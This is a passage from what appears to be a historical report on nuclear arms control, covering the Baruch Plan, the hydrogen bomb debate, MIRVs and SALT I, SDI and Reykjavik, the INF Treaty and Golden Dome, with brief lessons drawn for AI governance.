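John Ferguson, a State Department official, objected that an agreement without inspection would undercut the American position. The United States had insisted since 1946 that any disarmament plan include verification, and it was now giving priority to disclosure and verification. An agreement without either might lead people to think they were not essential. The verification requirement, adopted to prevent Soviet cheating, had become an argument against an agreement whose violations would be easy to detect. The meeting nonetheless agreed that Bush's idea deserved careful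 consideration.

The panel had little time before the United States exploded its device on 1 November 1952. In early September its members were still asking whether to write a report, because they feared a journalist would get hold of it, according to a State Department note at the Truman Library (1952).

### Why neither side gave anything up

The Baruch Plan and the attempts to stop the hydrogen bomb both count as no agreement on the scale of outcomes. The UN negotiations produced a unanimous committee resolution on arms reduction in December 1946, but it was only a statement, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union gave up any bombs, plants or lines of research.

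The strongest explanation for the Baruch Plan's failure is that Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, before the Americans had a plan to offer. In the Wilson Center essay, Holloway finds that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely, but he does not conclude that they thought agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. This is a recollection rather than a record from the time, but it is consistent with the cables, which deal mostly with wording and tactics.

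The reason, Gromyko said, was that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If so, the Soviet programme and the American monopoly are hard to separate as causes. As in the game, a government that expects its rival to race does better to race too. Truman's position gave Stalin reason to expect this. The United States was demobilising while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and it refused to give up its deterrent before adequate controls existed. By September 1948, according to Holloway, Truman had endorsed a policy of being ready to use atomic weapons promptly in a war.

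The order of steps made this worse, since each side proposed that the other take the early risk. Baruch's plan would have put uranium, the foundation of the Soviet programme, under international control while the United States still had its bombs. Gromyko's would have removed those bombs before anyone could verify that the Soviet Union was not making its own. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of scholarship that draws lessons for AI, reports one study's conclusions that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable. Other scholars in the review stress sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics, and some now want to revive international control for AI and other new technologies. A fairer schedule might have answered the charge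 of dominance, but there is little sign that it would have stopped Stalin from pursuing the bomb.

Whether an agreement could have prevented the hydrogen bomb is a more open question. A no-test agreement would have required no transfer of mines, no foreign inspectors and no destruction of existing weapons, so the main Soviet objections to the Baruch Plan would not have applied. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that the two governments may have missed a great opportunity, and notes that neither ever asked the other about an alternative. It also stresses that few Americans took part in the debate, which was secret until a late stage. Secrecy probably mattered more here than in 1946, when the main proposals were public. The committee had wanted the government to declassify enough about the hydrogen bomb to allow a public statement of policy.

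Even so, Stalin might have refused if asked. The committee had thought it far from certain that the Soviet Union could build a super within a decade, but Soviet scientists tested a bomb with thermonuclear fuel in August 1953, less than four years later. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's opposition to the super had been basically correct. He was judging whether the United States could safely have waited, and he did not settle whether the Soviet Union would have waited too.

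In 1949, advisers who understood the hydrogen bomb better than almost anyone expressed fear of it as a shared hazard. But the decision was Truman's, and he did not take their advice.

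## Multiple warheads and the first strategic arms talks, 1969 to 1972

Fermi and Rabi had wanted to stop the hydrogen bomb before its first test, because a test was the step that outsiders could detect. In the late 1960s, American officials had a similar opportunity with missiles that carried multiple warheads, and this time the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated.

A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, lets one missile attack several targets. After the main engines burn out, a small powered platform at the top of the missile turns, releases one warhead, adjusts its course and releases the next. American submarines had carried missiles with three warheads since 1964, but those warheads all fell around a single target.

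President Lyndon Johnson authorised the MIRV programme in January 1965. Officials justified it as a way to overwhelm a Soviet anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, a network of radars and interceptors, by sending more warheads than it could shoot down. MIRVs were also a cheap way to add warheads. The United States stopped adding missiles in 1967, when it had 1,054 on land and 656 in submarines, but with MIRVs it could multiply its warheads without building new launchers. In *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, 2016), the Russian analysts Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin write that few officials knew of the decision to put MIRVs on the main American missiles, and that those who did saw the decision as purely technical.

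### Why MIRVs favour the side that fires first

Suppose that two states each keep 100 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. The table gives the average result of a surprise attack.

| Attack | Missiles fired | Missiles the attacker keeps | Missiles the victim keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warhead per missile, one aimed at each silo | 100 | 0 | 20 |
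| Ten warheads per missile, one aimed at each silo | 10 | 90 | 20 |
| Ten warheads per missile, two aimed at each silo | 20 | 80 | 4 |

With single warheads, the attacker uses up its whole force and the victim still has 20 missiles. With MIRVs, the attacker can target all 100 silos with ten missiles of ten warheads each and keep 900 warheads in reserve. The victim's 20 surviving missiles carry 20 warheads, or 200 if it has MIRVs too. When both sides have MIRVs, whichever fires first gets this advantage, so a government that expects an attack has a reason to strike first.

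An 80% chance is a high estimate for the missiles of 1970. To fit three warheads on the Minuteman III, the new American land-based missile, designers had to limit each one to 170 kilotons instead of 1.2 megatons. With smaller warheads, destroying a hardened silo depended on accuracy, which improved later in the decade. An attacker also could not find submarines at sea, so Arbatov and Dvorkin judge that even a Soviet force with MIRVs could not have disarmed the United States. The Soviet Union was more exposed because it kept most of its strategic power in silos.

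American officials were making similar calculations by 1969. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) reports a forecast by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its heavy SS-9 missiles by 1978. Lawrence Lynn worked for Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser. Lynn told Kissinger that 400 such missiles could send 3,200 accurate warheads at the 1,000 Minuteman silos, and that this made a MIRV ban look good.

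### The proposals of 1970

The United States first flew a MIRV on 16 August 1968. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia a few days later ended plans for arms talks that autumn, and the Nixon administration did not open them until November 1969. Testing continued in the meantime. Gerard Smith, who ran the disarmament agency and would lead the American delegation, proposed in mid-1969 that both countries "stop where we are", with no MIRVs and no missile defences. The United States had flown only seven MIRV tests of the Minuteman by then, but Nixon did not let Smith propose the idea to the Soviets. Neither delegation mentioned MIRVs at the exploratory session in Helsinki.

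Tests were important because a rival could watch them with satellites and radar. While the administration was still arguing about a moratorium, *Time* pointed out that spy satellites could not show what a missile carried once MIRVs were in service. After the designers finished testing, a rival would need inspectors to look under the nose cone.

The main talks opened in Vienna in April 1970, and each side made an offer.

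| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

The Soviet Union had not yet tested a MIRV, so the American offer would have prevented it from developing one. The Americans could have kept manufacturing a weapon they had already tested. A member of the American delegation later told the broadcaster WGBH that the United States could have built up "thousands and thousands of MIRVs quite legally". The Soviet government also regarded on-site inspection as too intrusive.

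The Soviet offer had the opposite problem, because it would have closed the American production line while letting Soviet designers run flight tests until they caught up. The banned activities would have taken place inside factories and nose cones, where the United States could not see them without inspectors. Flight tests, the most visible sign of a MIRV programme, would have been legal and so no longer evidence of cheating.

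An obvious compromise was to ban all three activities. According to the WGBH interview, the delegation asked Washington for permission to add a production ban to the American proposal and keep the rest, including inspection. The White House refused.

Kieninger argues, with good evidence, that Nixon and Kissinger designed their offer to satisfy Congress and fail in Vienna. Nixon told Kissinger privately in October 1969 that MIRVs were the only issue "we really want to hold the line on". Kissinger's own scientific advisers, the State Department and the disarmament agency thought that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. Spiers (1970), in *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, had urged the State Department to keep the option of a ban open and find out what Moscow would accept. White House briefing notes from May 1972, held by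 the National Security Archive, instead attribute the failure to the terms of the Soviet counter-offer. The notes describe those terms correctly, but the White House had also prevented its own delegation from exploring a compromise.

In another chapter of the volume by Krepon and colleagues, Brendan Green and Austin Long are more sympathetic to the American leaders. They argue that successive administrations wanted missiles that could destroy silos because they thought restraint would unsettle allies and embolden Moscow. Nixon feared that Europe would be "finished" if the United States stopped modernising its weapons while the Soviet Union continued. This fear of the rival explains why Nixon would not stop alone, but it is a weaker reason to reject a mutual ban, since he also said that Europe would remain safe if the two sides set the balance together.

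### More warheads on the same launchers

The American MIRV went from its first test flight to service in 22 months. The negotiations took 30 months from Helsinki to signature.

| Date | Weapons | Talks |
|---|---|---|
| August 1968 | First American MIRV test | Invasion of Czechoslovakia prevents talks |
| November 1969 | American testing continues | Exploratory session opens in Helsinki |
| April 1970 | American testing nearly complete | Main talks open in Vienna |
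| June 1970 | First ten Minuteman IIIs enter service | Vienna session continues |
| March 1971 | First submarine with MIRVs goes on patrol | Talks continue |
| May 1972 | United States is deploying MIRVs | Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev sign the first agreements |
| Summer 1973 | Soviet MIRV testing begins | Talks on a second agreement |
| 1974 or 1975 | Soviet deployment begins | Outline of a second agreement, November 1974 |

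The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a treaty on missile defences and an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Interim Agreement was to last five years from October 1972, unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner. It limited launchers and allowed the Soviet Union more than the United States. The Department of Defense's official history puts the Soviet limits at 1,618 land-based missiles and 950 in submarines, compared with 1,054 American missiles on land and a smaller number at sea. The agreement did not limit warheads or MIRVs, in which the United States led. In June 1972, Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the permitted American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 on Soviet missiles.

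Kissinger told senators that the agreement had confined the competition to technology, where the United States had "a significant advantage". His argument fits well with Maurer's category of advantage-seeking. Three years earlier, Smith had warned Nixon's advisers that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

Between 1970 and 1978, MIRVs added about 5,000 warheads to the American strategic force, roughly doubling the total to almost 10,000 without increasing the planned number of launchers. After the Soviet Union began to deploy its own MIRVs, it added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Neither increase violated an agreement that counted launchers rather than warheads.

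Kissinger became much more worried about MIRVs once the Soviet Union was close to having them too. In March 1973, he told a colleague that even equal numbers would create "a first strike world again". In May, he asked Brezhnev to freeze Soviet MIRV tests on land-based missiles while the United States kept the MIRVs it had already deployed. Brezhnev refused. In private, Kissinger called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". The danger he described affected both sides, but the United States no longer had an unfinished MIRV programme to trade. In November 1974, the two governments provisionally agreed on a limit of 1,320 launchers with MIRVs for each side, which was more than either had at the time.

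### Limits on defences that did not yet exist

The ABM Treaty, signed in Moscow on the same day as the Interim Agreement, limited missile defense technology as well as the number of interceptors. Each country could defend two places, its capital and one missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*.

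The treaty's qualitative limits applied much earlier in a weapon's development. Neither side could "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. The treaty also banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*. One aim was to reduce "the pressures of technological change", according to the official commentary reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists. Both sides could still develop and test fixed land-based systems, but with no more than 15 launchers at agreed test ranges.

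These rules did not stop laboratory research. In practice, a rival could check compliance with the ban on development only when engineers tested equipment outside the laboratory, in view of satellites or other sensors.

The negotiators also had to consider future weapons. In 1972, ABM systems consisted of interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars, but a country might one day use lasers instead, much as Germany had switched to gas canisters at Ypres. Agreed Statement D, attached to the treaty, covered future systems "based on other physical principles" whose components could replace the existing ones. If such systems appeared, the two sides would discuss specific limits on them in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that handled questions about the treaty.

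Statement D required a discussion but did not say what limits should result. How much it restrained either side depended on whether the treaty's main bans already covered new technologies. If they did, a space-based laser was illegal from the start, and the statement mattered mainly for fixed land-based systems. The Reagan administration claimed in 1985 that they did not, so a country could develop and test the laser while the diplomats talked.

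An agreement on defences was easier to reach because neither side was determined to build a large system. The Soviet delegation quickly accepted an American proposal in April 1970 to allow only the defence of capitals, and that December Moscow offered a separate ABM agreement (*Nixon and Arms Control*, University of Virginia Press). The Soviet government wanted to avoid an expensive race in defences. Nixon's ABM programme, Safeguard, had survived in the Senate by a single vote in August 1969. Satellites could also see large radars and fixed launch sites much more easily than the contents of a missile's nose cone.

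On this report's scale, the ABM Treaty is a verified limit. The United States made a real concession, since Nixon had planned 12 Safeguard sites, but it may have given up little in practice. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) advised officials to argue that Safeguard deployments "would be limited in any case". But Kissinger later said the ABM programme was the only reason the United States had obtained SALT I, which suggests that Soviet leaders took the programme seriously.

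The treaty limited missile defences, which removed the main official reason for MIRVs, but deployment continued. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk (2016), observes that the arms race "didn't skip a beat". In a 1970 letter that helps explain why, David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, told Kissinger that MIRVs would be easier to defend before Congress if the Soviets kept a small ABM system around Moscow. By then, Packard was treating the Soviet defences as a useful argument for a weapon the Pentagon already wanted.

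### Whether Moscow would have accepted a ban

On 3 December 1974, Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully in 1969 and 1970". Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) calls this the closest Kissinger came to second-guessing his record on arms control. But the Senate had told him at the time what MIRVs would mean, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger the Revisionist* points out, and Lynn had given him the calculation about Minuteman in June 1969. In April 1970, the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling for an immediate suspension of the deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons.

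Kissinger defended himself by saying that the Soviet leaders were not ready to agree to a ban. There is some evidence for this. In 1969, the Soviet government approved a heavy missile with MIRVs, and the only proposal it made in Vienna would have protected its right to test. The Soviet Union was also years behind the United States in MIRV development, so it had little reason to accept a test ban that would keep it behind.

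The American delegate interviewed by WGBH disagreed. Senior Soviet officials had told the delegate that they believed their government would have accepted a test ban, even though the ban would have left the United States with the only tested MIRV. This is second-hand evidence, and those officials did not make the final decision, but the White House could have found out whether they were right by letting its delegation make the offer. It remains uncertain whether Moscow would have accepted a ban in 1969 or early 1970, though acceptance was much less likely after the summer of 1970.

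### When testing finished before the talks

By that summer, the United States had completed its tests. A test ban would still have been the easiest limit to check, but it would now have restrained only the Soviet Union. A ban on production and deployment would have treated the two sides more equally, but checking it would have required inspectors in missile factories and silos. A year of technical progress had therefore changed which agreements were possible, even if the proposals were worded the same. That left negotiators to limit launchers, which satellites could count, while designers put more warheads on each one.

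Kissinger later complained in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that supporters of arms control had played down how far technology was overtaking it. In this case, the Nixon administration had contributed to the problem. It took ten months to open talks, and in June 1969 it had 21 more Minuteman MIRV tests scheduled for the following year. When Senator Edward Brooke proposed a moratorium on testing, Kissinger advised Nixon that it "would tie your hand". A temporary halt would have given the negotiators more time while leaving the United States ahead. If AI shortens the design cycle, governments may have less time to decide whether to pause testing, but a new missile will still need flight tests that a rival can watch.

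## Missile defence research, Reykjavik and the 1987 missile treaty

On 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to develop a defence that could destroy ballistic missiles before they reached the United States. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which newspapers called Star Wars, formally began in January 1984. It was a research programme that had no interceptors in orbit and had not settled on a design for them. The ABM Treaty already banned a nationwide missile defence. In December 1987, the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than 1,800 missiles, and some of SDI's supporters credit the programme for this. People who believe that fear of a rival's research can win concessions cite this case more often than any other.

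### A weapon that existed only as research

SDI's planners hoped to hit missiles in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when the engines are burning and the warheads are still together. Lasers and particle beams looked promising because they cross thousands of kilometres almost instantly. The American Physical Society (APS), a professional body for physicists, set up a group to assess how close such weapons were to being usable. Its members included researchers from the weapons laboratories and the Air Force.

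In their 1987 *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis concluded that every candidate beam weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. Chemical lasers were the closest, but they had produced only a little over 200 kilowatts, and a weapon would need at least 20 megawatts. Excimer lasers, which fire ultraviolet pulses, had reached about 10 kilojoules a pulse and needed 100 megajoules, or 10,000 times as much. A laser powered by a nuclear explosion had worked in a test, but nobody had shown that it would make a useful weapon. Even in the best case, the group expected a decade or more of intensive research before anyone could make an informed decision about whether beam weapons would work and survive an attack.

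The group thought the attacker's options, such as decoys or strikes on the laser satellites, might be cheaper and easier to develop than the defences. It did not assess costs or review interceptor rockets in detail, so its findings do not cover all of SDI. Gregory Canavan of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory responded with a 70-page paper. In *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study*, Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel (1987) argued over whether the estimate of a decade was too pessimistic.

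Soviet experts had reached a similar view earlier. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War* describes a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov that the Soviet defence industry set up soon after Reagan's speech. The commission thought even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. By the estimates of experts in both countries, SDI's beam weapons were too far off to give Soviet leaders much reason to make concessions.

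### Two readings of the ABM Treaty

Engineers would eventually have to test a space laser outside the laboratory to find out whether it worked. For 13 years, American governments held that the ABM Treaty's ban on developing and testing space-based defences covered every technology. This interpretation became known as the narrow reading.

On 6 October 1985, Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television a different interpretation of the ABM treaty, known as the broad reading. The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* explains that government lawyers had concluded that the treaty did not ban the development and testing of defences that used new physical principles. The next day, Reagan's arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, reminded McFarlane in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*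 that the administration had been telling Congress and its allies the opposite.

The lawyers relied on Article II, which describes an ABM system in terms of the technology of 1972, and on Agreed Statement D, the promise to discuss limits on future systems. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987) argues that this statement would have been unnecessary if Article II already covered lasers. But under the narrow reading, the statement was still useful because it applied to new kinds of fixed land-based defence.

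The history of the treaty also favours the narrow reading. In May 1987, the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, sent Congress a study defending the broad reading. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, Sofaer acknowledged that some of Nixon's officials had implied the narrow reading before the Senate approved the treaty. Senator Sam Nunn based his case for the narrow reading largely on that record. Both countries had also kept to the narrow reading for 15 years.

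| | Laboratory research | Minor experiments in space | Testing a working component in space | Deployment in space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow reading | Allowed | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Broad reading, for new technologies | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Banned without further agreement |
| Soviet proposal at Reykjavik | Allowed | Banned | Banned | Banned |

After European allies protested, Secretary of State George Shultz promised later in October 1985 that the United States would keep to the narrow reading in practice, although it considered the broad one justified. He said its planned tests fitted within the narrow reading. The promise did not settle how large an experiment had to be before it counted as a component, and the Reykjavik summit broke down over a closely related question.

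### One word at Reykjavik

Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader in March 1985, met in Iceland on 11 and 12 October 1986. American officials expected only to prepare for a later summit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Reykjavik*, Gorbachev offered to halve strategic weapons and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and had already cut the Soviet demand for a commitment to the ABM Treaty from 15 years to ten. By the last afternoon, the two sides were comparing the texts summarised below, which appear in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986).

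| | Soviet text | American text |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | No withdrawal for ten years | No withdrawal for ten years |
| Space defences during that time | Research and testing in laboratories only | Research, development and testing "permitted by the ABM Treaty" |
| First five years | Halve strategic offensive arms | Halve strategic offensive arms |
| Next five years | Eliminate the rest | Eliminate all ballistic missiles |
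| After ten years | Negotiate what to do next | Either side may deploy defences |

The two sides seemed to resolve their differences on offensive weapons during the session. Gorbachev objected that the American text would have left bombers and their weapons in place. Reagan said it would be fine to eliminate all nuclear weapons, Gorbachev agreed, and Shultz replied, "Let's do it." Reagan and Gorbachev also agreed to limit intermediate-range missiles to 100 warheads per side, with none in Europe.

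Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on whether to confine SDI testing to the laboratory. Reagan acknowledged that the two governments disagreed about what the ABM Treaty allowed, and he wanted their negotiators in Geneva to settle the question later. That would have left the United States free to apply the broad reading in the meantime. Gorbachev insisted on the word "laboratory" and said he would look like a fool if he went home without it. Reagan had promised Americans not to give up SDI, and he asked Gorbachev to accept the American wording as a personal favour. Gorbachev refused, and the meeting ended with nothing signed.

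The Soviet proposal was narrower than the argument suggests. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* shows that it applied to the space-based parts of a defence and did not affect the permitted tests of fixed land-based systems. Both countries could have done any research in the laboratory and designed weapons by computer without limit. The rule would have stopped the work at about the point where the other side could begin to see it.

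Velikhov later offered Nitze a way around the word. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* on their meeting describes a plan to set numerical limits and allow research below them. Nitze then discussed the idea with John Rhinelander, who had also worked on the 1972 treaty. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* on that discussion records that both thought the real issue was what counted as a component. Velikhov's plan would have set a threshold for each type of laser, much as the treaty already separated large radars from small ones by power and antenna size. A measurement would have replaced the argument about words, although someone would still have had to measure a laser in orbit. The two governments never adopted the plan.

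### Separating the missiles from SDI

The two countries eventually gave up weapons that were already in Europe. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In 1979, NATO decided to negotiate and to deploy 464 American cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles from December 1983. In November 1981, 16 months before the SDI speech, Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in November 1983. When talks resumed in 1985, the two sides agreed to consider intermediate-range missiles, strategic weapons and space defences together.

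Gorbachev kept this package at Reykjavik, so the American refusal to limit SDI also blocked the missile agreement. On 30 October 1986, the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, discussed a softer position that would allow tests in the air and at ground sites but not in space. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) says that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula. This seems too strong, since Reagan had refused to give up testing in space. In November, Shultz declined to discuss the new Soviet proposals.

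Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, recommended separating the issues in a memorandum of 25 February 1987. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) calls it surprising that Yakovlev did not base the case on SDI or Soviet security. His main concern was American politics. Reagan had less than two years left in office and was weakened by the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales, so only a major initiative could produce an agreement in time. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, which would hurt its image in Europe, and a new offer would help repair it.

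The Politburo agreed the next day. The minutes, published as the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987), record that Andrei Gromyko, who had opposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package, though he admitted that this was a step backwards. Gorbachev still wanted to stop the United States from using the broad reading of the ABM Treaty, but no longer made the missile agreement depend on it. The Soviet Union announced the change on 28 February, and the Americans presented a draft treaty four days later.

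The largest Soviet concessions followed. In April, Gorbachev told Shultz that the Soviet Union would include shorter-range missiles in the treaty, although it had many more of them than the United States. Shultz also pressed him to include the SS-23, a new mobile missile. Soviet officials put its range at 400 kilometres, too short for the treaty to cover, but the Soviet Union later destroyed all 239 of its SS-23s, which angered many in its armed forces. In July, Gorbachev agreed to give up the missiles in Asia as well. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987.

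### Missiles destroyed and inspections accepted

The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear warheads or not.

| Missiles destroyed | Intermediate range (over 1,000 km) | Shorter range (500 to 1,000 km) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 889 | 957 | 1,846 |
| United States | 677 | 169 | 846 |

Both countries finished destroying the missiles covered by the treaty by the end of May 1991. The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987) describes how they checked each other. They exchanged lists of missiles and sites, which they updated every six months. Inspectors confirmed the first lists in 1988, watched the destruction of missiles and visited bases after they closed. For 13 years, they could also make a limited number of short-notice visits to sites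 currently or formerly on the lists.

Each country could also keep inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk made a permitted missile with a stage that looked like part of a banned one, so satellites could not reliably tell the two missiles apart. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the plant and up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived at Magna, Utah, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The inspectors checked vehicles leaving the plants, so they did not need to enter the design offices.

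On the scale of outcomes, the INF Treaty is a verified limit. Both sides gave up weapons they had already built, but the treaty placed no restrictions on SDI.

### Whether SDI forced the concessions

The claim that it did has some basis. Soviet leaders feared SDI, and Gorbachev wrote to Reagan in September 1987 about the danger of offensive weapons in space. Some writers argue that the prospect of a technological race convinced Moscow that its economy could not keep up and that it had to make concessions. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, takes a milder view in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, where he says he thinks the programme played some role in ending the Cold War.

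The order of events is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim. The Soviet Union refused to sign a separate missile treaty while it was demanding limits on SDI, and it made its concessions after it dropped that demand. A supporter of SDI could answer that dropping the demand was itself a concession, and Gromyko seems to have seen it that way. But the Soviet Union got nothing in return, so it had probably become less afraid of SDI.

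Podvig's evidence comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee. The Soviet government first responded to SDI by expanding its own programmes. In July 1985, it approved two large collections of projects, one for ground-based defences and one for space weapons. Most of the projects already existed, and their managers used SDI to protect their budgets. Few of the new projects got beyond paper studies. Podvig therefore thinks the response is unlikely to have measurably strained the Soviet economy.

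After Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for proposals to defeat an American defence cheaply. Engineers suggested faster-burning engines, better decoys and missiles that rotated so that a laser could not heat one spot. One design replaced a missile's single second stage with eight, which would give the defence many more targets early in the flight. Podvig believes these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to reduce their weapons without limits on SDI. This is plausible, but the engineers presented the full programme in July 1987, five months after the Politburo had agreed to negotiate the missile treaty separately from SDI. Earlier studies, which dated back to 1984, may already have given Soviet leaders that confidence.

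SDI also encouraged the Soviet Union to develop new weapons. Albatros, a project added to the Soviet countermeasures in 1987, included a vehicle that would glide through the atmosphere to avoid American interceptors. Soviet engineers tested the vehicle twice in 1990. Russia tested it again in 2004 and presented it as a response to newer American defences.

Scientists helped Soviet leaders see that they could answer SDI without copying it. Velikhov led a second group, outside the defence industry, that worked with American scientists and published its findings. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that such contacts changed Soviet policy. But scientific advice alone cannot explain when the policy changed. The group's first drafts were circulating in Moscow in 1983, yet the government approved its own large programme in 1985, and Gorbachev refused Reagan's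 terms in 1986. The advice seems to have influenced policy only when a leader who wanted arms reductions needed a reason not to wait for limits on SDI.

The Soviet Union did restrain one of its own research projects. Skif-DM was a test spacecraft for an anti-satellite laser, due to release targets in orbit and track them with radar and a low-power laser. In February 1987, officials cancelled these experiments, probably because they would have undermined the Soviet case against testing weapons in space. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit that May, and work on its successor had stopped by September. This is a better example of restraint in weapons research than anything in the INF Treaty, but the Soviet Union acted alone and the United States promised nothing in return.

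Military spending was a heavy burden on the Soviet economy with or without SDI, which gave Gorbachev a separate reason to want fewer weapons. However, Podvig finds that moving money to civilian uses did not become prominent in internal discussions until about 1988.

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986 was closer to a shared hazard, because it spread radioactive material across Europe. It may have strengthened Gorbachev's opposition to nuclear weapons, but he had already proposed in January 1986 to abolish them by 2000, as the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) recounts.

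The war scare of 1983 is even harder to connect to the treaty. That November, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons alarmed some Soviet officials, though historians disagree about how alarmed they were. According to Podvig, the Soviet negotiating position had hardly changed when the two sides agreed to new talks a year later. The scare may have had more effect on Reagan, whose public statements about the Soviet Union became more conciliatory early in 1984.

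Fear of American missiles already in Europe explains more of what the Soviet Union gave up than SDI does. A Pershing II could reach Soviet territory within minutes. The National Security Archive reports that the Soviet military supported the treaty because it would remove the missiles that Soviet leaders found most threatening, although it opposed some of the terms, especially the loss of shorter-range missiles. Unlike SDI, which was still research, the Pershing II was a finished weapon that the United States could offer to destroy. SDI seems to have delayed this exchange, because Moscow first spent two years trying to limit the research.

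### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a new national missile defence, later named Golden Dome, to protect the country from all missile attacks, including Russian and Chinese ones. Like SDI, it depends partly on weapons that do not yet exist. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for interceptors that would orbit the Earth, and flight tests are due to start in 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

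China urged the United States to abandon the plan as soon as Trump presented it in May 2025. Russia was more relaxed. A Kremlin spokesman called the plan a "sovereign matter" for Washington and said there were no details to assess yet, as TRT World's *China reckons US 'Golden Dome' plan risks space militarisation* reports. A year later, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin jointly called the project an "obvious threat to strategic stability". Reuters' *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans* adds that Russia backed China's refusal to join nuclear talks with Washington and Moscow. So far, the project has brought Russia and China closer together, and neither has offered to reduce its weapons.

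The United States has not accepted any limits either. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and reached only modest agreements, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). In September, the general in charge of Golden Dome had described a narrower first stage that would, by 2028, use existing technology against attacks by smaller hostile states or surprise strikes on American leaders. The second stage would still add beam weapons and other new technology by 2035, so the narrower first stage may not be a response to the objections.

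Cost is a likelier reason for the narrower start. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that the full system would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while the Pentagon estimated that its own programme would cost $185 billion over 10 years. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that the budget office also expected a large Russian or Chinese attack to overwhelm the system. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) warns that Golden Dome could start an arms race without providing the promised protection.

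In their joint statement, Xi and Putin said that governments must consider offensive and defensive weapons together. Gorbachev took the same position at Reykjavik but gave it up four months later to get the 1987 missile treaty. He could cite the ABM Treaty to oppose tests in space, but the United States left that treaty in 2002, so no agreement now prevents it from testing the new interceptors in orbit.

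## Test bans and the move from explosions to computation

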